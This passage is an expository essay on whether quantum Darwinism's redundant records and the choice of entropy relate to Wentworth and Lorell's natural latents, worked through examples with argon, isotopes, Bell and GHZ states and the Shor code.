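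Even if there were a unique finest description, its entropy might not be the one people use. An engineer may describe a gas by its total energy and volume, even if its temperature varies from place to place. Coarser descriptions have at least as much entropy, so the finest quasiclassical description gives the lowest value in the family. Low initial entropy and a slow approach to equilibrium distinguish the quasiclassical descriptions from the even-or-odd partition, but many cell sizes share both advantages.

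### Recorded variables and predictable variables

Having many records and having a closed equation are different properties. The Moon's position has both, but a variable can have either one alone.

The direction of a fission track in mica is recorded but not predictable. In a track 10 micrometres long and 5 nanometres wide, any stretch of 0.1 micrometres is enough to determine the direction to within about 3 degrees, so the track contains about 100 records of it. The direction doesn't change afterwards, but it was random when the atom decayed, and no equation for the mica's density and temperature could have predicted it. The direction also has almost no effect on the entropy. Learning which of 1,000 directions a track took removes ln 1,000, or about 7, from an entropy of more than 10^22 per gram of mica.

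The exact number of molecules in a sealed, opaque box is predictable because it never changes, but it is hardly recorded. This number is one of the variables in Gell-Mann and Hartle's limiting case of a single cell that fills the whole box. Suppose it is about 10^20, with a random spread of 10^10, and the numbers in separate regions vary independently. Specifying the exact total then takes about 35 bits. Counting the molecules in 1% of the box gives only 0.007 bits of information about the total, and counting those in half the box gives half a bit.

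The number of molecules does have records if the parts are different times instead of different places. *Natural Latents* considers a system in which one component of the state stays constant over some period while the motion thoroughly scrambles the rest. The constant component can be determined from either the earlier or the later state, and the two states are otherwise nearly independent, so the component is approximately a natural latent between them. Conservation is therefore a kind of redundancy across time, but it doesn't guarantee the redundancy across separate fragments of the environment that quantum Darwinism requires.

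Many new records form where prediction fails. Riedel expects them wherever chaotic motion amplifies small quantum fluctuations and the surroundings then decohere the results. On his account, the recorded variables follow classical paths only while Ehrenfest's theorem applies, which requires wave packets to stay narrow. A search for recorded variables would therefore find the outcomes of many chance events as well as the densities of fluids.

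### Temperature in an oven

Two claims about redundancy in thermal equilibrium seem to contradict each other, but both are correct because they refer to different probability distributions. Riedel says that local measurements in separate parts of an oven at uniform temperature are "completely uncorrelated", and that systems in thermal equilibrium lack redundant records. *Natural Latents* uses the temperature of a gas in equilibrium as a standard example of a natural latent, since any one chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of it.

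Consider chunks of argon with n = 10^8 atoms each, which at atmospheric pressure are about 1.6 micrometres wide. In units where Boltzmann's constant is 1, the kinetic energy of an atom at temperature T has an average of 3T/2 and a variance of 3T²/2. The total energy of a chunk therefore determines the temperature with a relative error of

√(2/(3n)) ≈ 8 × 10^(−5),

or about 0.02 K near 300 K.

Suppose first that the temperature is known to be exactly 300 K. One chunk may give a reading of 300.02 K, but this is a chance fluctuation of that chunk alone. The probabilities for two distant chunks multiply, so the chunks share no information. Riedel describes this situation.

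Now suppose that the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 290 and 310 K. A reading from one chunk narrows this range from 20 K to a few hundredths of a degree, which gives about 7.6 bits of information about the temperature. Readings from two chunks share only about 7.1 bits, because each has its own error. Given the temperature, they again share no information. *Natural Latents* describes this second situation and states that the temperature is uncertain before anyone observes the gas.

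Temperature is still only an approximate natural latent, because no chunk determines its exact value. If we round it to the nearest degree, one chunk leaves only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value. But two chunks then share about 2.8 bits that the rounded value doesn't explain, which is the same problem we had with the coin's bias.

Whether the shared information is objective depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the oven is at 300 K and somebody hasn't read the thermostat, the 7.1 bits come from that person's probabilities and vanish when the person reads it, so the redundancy depends on what that person knows.

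But suppose that a quantum event set the thermostat to either 290 or 310 K, so that the wavefunction contains a branch for each temperature. The two temperatures differ by about 800 times a chunk's typical error, so in the whole wavefunction almost every chunk holds a nearly perfect record of which branch it is in. Within either branch, the temperature is fixed and the chunks are uncorrelated. In this case, the redundancy is a property of the physical state and doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance.

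These records distinguish the two branches, but they don't determine how to group the gas's states within a branch. Nearly all the entropy comes from that grouping. A litre of argon has an entropy of more than 10^23 k_B, while uncertainty about which branch is the right one adds only k_B ln 2.

### Three entropies for the same gas

The oven with the quantum thermostat also shows how three definitions of entropy differ. Gell-Mann and Hartle's entropy is the largest compatible with the average values of the chosen quantities. Riedel's branches suggest a second definition, the Shannon entropy of the branches' probabilities, which are their squared lengths. The third is observational entropy, as Šafránek and colleagues define it.

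Suppose the oven contains a litre of argon at fixed volume, and let S̄ be the average of the argon's thermodynamic entropies at 290 and 310 K. The table compares the three entropies for the state that contains both branches.

| Entropy | Value for the argon | Effect of merging alternatives | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| From average values | S̄ + 2 × 10^19 | Never lowers it | Which quantities to average, over what cells, and whether to describe one branch or both |
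| Of branch weights | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | Never raises it | The length scale for records, and which recorded observables to follow |
| Observational, from the energy | S̄ + 0.69 | Never lowers it | Which observables to measure, how finely, and in what order if they disturb one another |

The first value is so large because the average energy of the two branches is the energy of argon at 300 K. A description that keeps only this average cannot distinguish an oven that is certainly at 300 K from one that is at 290 or 310 K. Observational entropy based on the energy does distinguish them, so not knowing the branch adds only ln 2 to that entropy. Average values give the usual thermodynamic entropy only when one applies the formula within one branch.

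The entropy of branch weights measures uncertainty about which macrostate the gas is in, and leaves out the much larger number of microstates inside each one. Coarse-graining therefore lowers it. For example, merging four equally likely branches into two pairs reduces it from ln 4 to ln 2. Merging macrostates raises the Boltzmann entropy, because each merged macrostate contains more microstates.

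Riedel leaves open whether this entropy is related to the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how quickly chaotic motion makes a system unpredictable. He expects the number of branches to grow exponentially, though in a finite system this can't go on forever. He also asks whether the loss of records as a system reaches equilibrium is connected with the disappearance of its branches. If it is, the entropy of branch weights might fall while the thermodynamic entropy approaches its maximum, in which case the first could hardly replace the second.

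### Whether finer control yields more work

A gas's entropy limits how much work someone can extract from it, so one can test a choice of macrostates by checking whether anyone could exceed that limit. Wallace gives the example of two boxes of chlorine at the same temperature and pressure, one containing only the isotope chlorine-35 and the other only chlorine-37. Alice can't tell the isotopes apart and can extract no work by letting the gases mix. Bob has membranes that let one isotope through and block the other, so he can make each gas push on a membrane as it slowly expands into both boxes. For one mole of gas in total at 300 K, he could extract up to about 1.7 kilojoules of work.

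Besides finer control, Bob needs the boxes to start with different isotope contents, and he needs to know which isotope is in which box. If both boxes start with the same mixture, his membranes are useless, and he and Alice agree about the entropy. Knowing which isotope is where takes only one bit of information, and erasing that bit from his memory afterwards takes at least 3 × 10^(−21) joules, which is negligible next to the work he gains.

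The isotopes satisfy both criteria discussed above. Each is conserved and spreads by a predictable diffusion equation. If the proportion of isotopes in a uniform gas is uncertain, every chunk of the gas also records it, and 10^8 atoms of ordinary chlorine are enough to determine it to within about 0.004 percentage points. Gell-Mann and Hartle's finest quasiclassical description would therefore include the isotopes, as Bob's does. Alice's entropy still correctly predicts what she can do, even though one could say that Bob's is the natural entropy and that she has chosen a coarser one.

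Other agents can do more than one would expect from the finest quasiclassical description. In spin-echo experiments, the spins in a sample seem to relax to equilibrium, but return to their original order when physicists apply the same operation in reverse. The order had survived in correlations that the equilibrium description leaves out. So which entropy applies depends on what an agent can do. Wallace compares the equilibrium entropy of a gas with the Boltzmann entropy based on where its particles actually are, and concludes that there is "no fact of the matter as to which entropy is correct".

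Gell-Mann and Hartle similarly accept that whether a process such as shredding a document counts as irreversible depends on how much effort someone can spend on reversing it. Shredders used to cut documents in only one direction. After the people who seized the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979 pieced together the shredded papers and published them, offices switched to shredders that cut in two directions.

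Even an agent that can carry out any operation the laws of motion allow is limited in how much energy it can extract from a gas. The relevant entropy for this agent is the von Neumann entropy of the gas's own state. If the gas is isolated and the agent knows its exact quantum state, the agent can in principle extract all the energy above the lowest possible level. If the gas is in the canonical state, the standard equilibrium state at a given temperature, Wallace shows that the agent can extract no energy without changing the volume or drawing on some other resource.

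A gas may be in that state because it has become entangled with its surroundings, which is one interpretation of heat baths that Wallace mentions. Information about its details has then leaked out, and nobody who acts on the gas alone can recover it. In this case decoherence does set an objective limit on the available work. But it determines an entropy, not a partition into macrostates, and the entropy still depends on where one draws the boundary between the gas and its surroundings.

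## Whether quantum records support natural abstractions

Quantum records don't determine how to partition the states of a gas, but they may still support Wentworth's theory of concepts, which also relies on information that exists in many copies. In one ideal case, the variable the environment records is exactly a natural latent. Quantum physics can then explain why different observers have the same classical data, but it is much less clear that quantum physics explains why they would form the same concepts from those data.

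### Comments that link the two fields

Riedel pointed out the connection in 2023, in a comment on Chan, Lang and Jenner's critique of Wentworth's programme, but warned that it might be tenuous. Like Wentworth, he was looking for variables with records in many separate places. The critics had objected that Wentworth's definitions depend on which variables one starts with. Riedel noted that the definition of wavefunction branches faces the same difficulty, and that several physicists, himself included, rely on spatial locality to resolve it. Operations confined to single patches of space should leave the division into branches unchanged, while operations that mix patches may alter it. The critics' example replaces the positions of two particles with their centre of mass and separation. This mixes two places, so by Riedel's standard it changes the parts rather than just relabelling them.

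Riedel also thought that Wentworth had neglected the most useful property of variables such as temperature and pressure, that they obey closed equations. Wentworth (2025) still counted this as an open problem two years later in *The Plan*, an annual account of his research. He wrote that natural latents might show which variables belong in high-level laws, but that they reveal little about the laws themselves.

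A commenter on the online post of *Natural Latents* asked why natural latents are needed if the environment, including brains and databases, already stores information redundantly and so makes it objective, as quantum Darwinism describes. One reply was that explaining understanding requires studying things that understand. Another was that quantum Darwinism establishes only intersubjectivity, whereas natural latents concern the compressed descriptions that brains and AI systems form. Someone also suggested that humans and AI systems would understand good and evil in the same way if these were pointer states. The answer was that this only means good and evil would be objective if somebody could build a classical detector for them. Physics can explain why everyone reads a detector the same way, but it doesn't determine which detector to build.

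### A pointer value as a natural latent

In the philosophical literature, Mason comes closest to a formal link by arguing that records indicate screening off, where some facts make other details irrelevant. The mediation condition is a precise form of screening off. The next step seems to be unpublished, but it follows directly from the definition of spectrum broadcast structure.

Suppose that a system and f fragments of its environment have this structure, and that the observer of fragment k measures it and gets the result xₖ. For a given pointer value i, the joint state of the fragments is a product, so the probabilities multiply:

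P(x₁, …, x_f | i) = P(x₁ | i) P(x₂ | i) … P(x_f | i).

This is the mediation condition, with the pointer value as the latent. It holds whatever the observers choose to measure on their own fragments.

The redundancy condition is more demanding. Different pointer values leave each fragment in perfectly distinguishable states, so an observer can learn the pointer value i with certainty, but only by making the right measurement. If a fragment is a qubit in state 0 or 1 depending on the pointer value, an observer who measures it in the +/− basis gets a random result and learns nothing about i.

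When all the observers make suitable measurements, the pointer value is an exact natural latent over their results. The translation theorem then implies that any variable that makes the results independent determines the pointer value, and that any variable each result reveals on its own is a function of the pointer value. Two observers could therefore have very different theories of what lies behind their readings, and someone could still work out the pointer value from either theory, as long as each accounts for all the correlations.

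Real records are imperfect, so the errors matter. In the example with 100 environment qubits, the two record states of a single qubit overlap by 0.8, and those of a fragment of m qubits by 0.8^m. The best measurement on such a fragment identifies the system's value wrongly with probability

e = ½[1 − √(1 − 0.8^(2m))].

It leaves h(e) bits of uncertainty, where h is the binary entropy. The mediation error is zero because the fragments are exactly independent given the system's value. The theorem implies that any other mediator leaves at most 2h(e) bits of uncertainty about the pointer value.

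| Qubits per fragment | Number of fragments | Error of the best measurement | Uncertainty left (bits) | Limit for any other mediator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 0.72 | No useful limit |
| 5 | 20 | 2.8% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.029 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.003% | 0.0005 | 0.001 |

The limit for single qubits is useless because it exceeds one bit, which is all the uncertainty there was to begin with. With fragments of ten qubits, the limit is 0.06 bits, so someone who knows any other mediator can name the pointer value correctly at least 97% of the time. No proof could reduce this limit below 0.029 bits, because one observer's own result is a mediator and leaves that much uncertainty.

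Records quickly become more accurate as fragments grow, because doubling the size of a fragment squares the overlap. For everyday objects in daylight, scattered light leaves more than enough records, so imperfect records are not the main obstacle to treating pointer values as natural latents.

### Records that are not independent

A more serious obstacle is that real fragments of the environment share information about many things at once. Le and Olaya-Castro use a definition of objectivity that allows these extra correlations. A state with such correlations satisfies Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition but may violate their mediation condition.

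The theorem still guarantees that any mediator determines the pointer value, because this direction requires only that the pointer value be redundant. But the pointer value may no longer account for everything the observers' results have in common.

Suppose two cameras film a coin toss outdoors, and both record which face lands up and how cloudy it is. Someone who knows the face can still learn about the brightness of one picture from the other, so the face alone doesn't mediate between the pictures. A natural latent would also have to include the weather. Quantum Darwinism avoids this complication because someone has already named the coin as the system. The theory of natural latents doesn't require a named system, but a latent then has to cover everything the parts share.

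In the counterexample of Feller and colleagues, the conclusion depends heavily on which measurement results one compares. When the system is 0, measuring each of three fragments gives 0. When the system is 1, each measurement gives 1 or 2, and the number of 1s is always odd.

| Parts | Exact natural latent |
|---|---|
| Two fragments, with the third ignored | The system's value |
| Three separate fragments | None |
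| One fragment; the other two together | The complete reading of the first fragment |

In the last case, two observers who pool their readings can work out the first observer's reading exactly. The first observer and the pair therefore share more than the system's value. The physical state is the same in all three rows, which differ only in how the observers are grouped.

### Why the observers have common data

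Wentworth and Lorell assume two agents who agree on the probabilities of the same observations. Quantum mechanics doesn't guarantee that a single joint probability distribution exists for everything the agents might measure. For example, no such distribution covers the results of all the tests that two separate observers could choose to make on a Bell pair.

A state with spectrum broadcast structure has a joint distribution over the results of all possible tests on its fragments. For each pointer value, every possible test on each fragment is assigned an independent result. Averaging over the pointer values then gives a distribution that reproduces the predictions for every combination of tests on separate fragments. Decoherence and independent records thus supply the joint distribution that the classical theorem assumes.

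Baldijão, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of noncontextuality under quantum Darwinism*, prove a related result about noncontextual models that doesn't require full broadcast structure. A noncontextual model gives each way of preparing a system a probability distribution over underlying states, and gives the same distribution to any two preparations that no measurement can tell apart. It treats measurement outcomes in a corresponding way. No such model reproduces all of quantum theory, but they show that one can explain the results of observers who read only fragments, provided each fragment encodes the recorded value well enough.

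Good records help because, as Baldijão and colleagues show, record states that are easy enough to tell apart form the corners of a simplex, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. Every point inside a simplex is a mixture of the corners in exactly one way. A square lacks this property, because its centre is the midpoint of both diagonals. For example, the qubit states |0⟩, |1⟩, |+⟩ and |−⟩ form a square. If a fragment uses them to record four values, an equal mixture of the first two is identical to an equal mixture of the last two, as with Zeh's batches of neutrons, so the fragment's state does not determine the probabilities of the four values. But if all four values are equally likely, an observer of this fragment can guess the value correctly at most half the time, so requiring good records rules out this encoding.

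In a simplex, the recorded values can serve as the model's underlying states, and ordinary probability theory applies to them. This explains why agents who learn about the world from records can use the kind of model that Wentworth and Lorell assume. Baldijão and colleagues leave open which physical interactions produce good enough records. They also find that contextuality can disappear even where quantum Darwinism fails, so redundant records are enough to explain classical data but are not the only possible explanation.

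The more ambitious *Natural Probability* (2024) sketches a physical theory of probability in which classical information consists of quantum records localised in spacetime, and presents this version of quantum Darwinism as compatible with quantum field theory. If the sketch succeeds, the probabilities on which two agents agree would have a physical source rather than being just an assumption about the agents.

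### Two rival latents in a Bell pair

When there are only two records, the choice of measurement can determine which latent the observers share. If both observers of a Bell pair test for 0 or 1, their results always match, and the common result is an exact natural latent. The same is true if both test for + or −, but the common result of one test can't be worked out from that of the other.

This is consistent with the theorem that two exact natural latents over the same parts determine each other. The theorem assumes that the agents have the same observables, and the two kinds of test produce different observables. If one observer tests for 0 or 1 and the other for + or −, the results are unrelated and only a constant is a natural latent.

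A third qubit removes the tie. In the GHZ state, three observers who test for 0 or 1 still get matching results, so they share an exact natural latent. If all three test for + or −, the number of minuses is always even. Any two results are independent of each other, so only a constant is redundant. But two results together determine the third, so a constant doesn't mediate, and there is no exact natural latent over the three separate results. Redundancy across several parts therefore favours one kind of measurement over others in Wentworth's setting, as it does in quantum Darwinism.

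### Concepts such as "tree"

Most concepts that interest Wentworth have little to do with a choice between quantum measurements. Sunlight scattered by ten animals in a field records the shape and colour of each animal many times over. There are 115,975 ways to sort ten animals into kinds. If the animals are distinguishable, the light records every sorting equally well, because anything one can calculate from a recorded variable has just as many records as the variable itself. Einselection rules out a superposition of a dog in two places, but it gives no reason to put two dogs in one class and a goat in another.

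Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post on *Natural Latents* takes individual dogs, not fragments of light, as the parts for the concept of a dog. The redundancy therefore has a different origin. Dogs resemble one another because they inherited copies of similar genes, and biologists can explain that without settling how quantum mechanics gives rise to a classical world.

A reader of Wentworth's annual account objected that the theory lumps together particular objects, such as one rigid body, and clusters of things, such as "tree". The comparison with physics supports this distinction, because quantum Darwinism helps explain why everyone in a park can find out where an oak stands, but not why they should group oaks with pines and leave out bamboo. The same reader suggested that love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but less so for AI systems, because they depend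 on the architecture of a mind. If that is right, more copies of the data in the environment wouldn't make human and AI concepts converge.

Even Wentworth's main physical example doesn't depend on records in an outside environment. In a box of gas, collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules until only energy, particle number and volume still help an observer predict anything. Wentworth argues that this holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it follows from the gas and not from the observer's mind. The argument resembles Gell-Mann and Hartle's in that these variables remain useful because they are conserved. It would work equally well if no light could escape the box.

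Ollivier and colleagues note that stable observables need not be redundantly recorded in quantum theory either. A variable can therefore be a good candidate for a natural abstraction even though quantum Darwinism gives it no special status.

### Recorded but ignored, useful but unrecorded

Sunlight records the position of every grain on the surface of a beach, about 4 million per square metre if the grains are half a millimetre wide, yet nobody has a concept for any particular grain. Zurek calls this indiscriminate copying "quantum spam". Riedel made a similar point to Wentworth's critics, saying that his own work uses redundancy to find variables that behave classically, whether or not they interest any mind.

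Natural latents don't automatically filter out this detail. Two sharp photographs of the beach both show the grains, so a natural latent between them would have to include the grains' positions. Distance removes some of the detail, much as in the Telephone theorem. From a kilometre away, a camera with a lens 2 cm wide can't separate points less than about 3 cm apart, so only the broad shape of the beach remains. But what remains depends on where the cameras are and how wide their lenses are, so someone still has to specify a distance that suits the purpose.

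Other useful quantities, such as the population of a country, have no natural records. The number of people in one district reveals little about the total, and no small fragment of scattered light contains it. Many copies of the total exist only after officials have counted everyone and published the result. A natural latent across districts would miss the total for the same reason that quantum Darwinism does.

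Nico-Katz's framework covers every way in which groups of parts could carry the same information, such as when one part alone reveals what two others reveal only jointly. There are 18 such relations among three parts and 7,579 among five. Quantum Darwinism and natural latents both concentrate on the strictest of them, complete redundancy, in which every part carries the information by itself. That is the right relation for explaining how separate observers can agree, but it isn't obviously right for explaining which concepts are useful, because people also combine evidence from different places.

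### Parts that give incompatible answers

Riedel's appeal to locality answers only part of the critics' objection. It excludes variables that mix distant places, but it doesn't determine which places to group together. In Wentworth's classical examples, different groupings can give different latents, though all of them can have definite values at once. For example, the number of red particles on the left of a box can be definite at the same time as how many of particles 1 and 3 are there.

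Quantum latents can conflict. In the nine-qubit Shor code, three observers who each hold a row can all measure the sign, which is then an exact natural latent over their results. Three observers who each hold a column can do the same with the parity. But sign and parity are incompatible, so nobody can combine the two latents into a finer description. Both groupings use whole qubits and leave each qubit in place. Riedel's length scale can exclude at least one grouping, but that brings back the question of what sets the scale.

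Nico-Katz accepts that the choice of parts depends on the problem. The choice of redundancy measure also depends on the problem, and researchers have proposed many definitions. The stricter of Nico-Katz's own two measures, which relies on processing each fragment alone, is very sensitive to small changes. If a fragment holds either |0⟩ or |1⟩, an observer can convert these into two slightly non-orthogonal states, but nobody can convert those back exactly. The natural latent conditions are less sensitive because their errors are amounts of entropy, and small imperfections usually add little to them, but these conditions still apply only after someone has chosen the parts.

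### What kind of support the physics gives

Experiments that find redundant quantum records are only weak evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is about minds, and light would carry the same information about dogs and sand even if every kind of mind categorized them differently.

Comparing minds would give better evidence. *Natural Latents* cites work suggesting that different modern neural networks largely converge on common internal representations, and the practical success of merging separately trained networks. Wentworth wants to train networks of several designs on data from real physical systems and look for structure they all represent. Such comparisons test the hypothesis directly, but networks trained on photographs and text that people selected may agree partly because of that selection.

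The physics is more useful as an explanation. It shows how many observers can get the same classical data without disturbing the object, and why ordinary probabilities apply to those data. This supports two premises of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, but they are the part of the theory least in doubt. Wentworth's critics mostly accept them and instead dispute the choice of variables and the step from shared data to shared concepts.

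For concepts such as "dog", the connection between quantum records and natural abstractions is closer to an analogy. The same theorem covers photons that scatter off one dog and dogs that descend from common ancestors, but genes copy information by a different process, so findings about how photons copy it do not apply to genes.

The theory of natural latents may help physicists with an objection from Fields, that observers can't prove their readings are copies of information about one object and so must assume it. A natural latent over the readings doesn't require this assumption, because it is defined only by the readings' probabilities. But it also can't identify the object. If a technician always sets the second instrument to match the first, the common reading is a perfect natural latent, but the observers may wrongly believe that both instruments measured the same thing.
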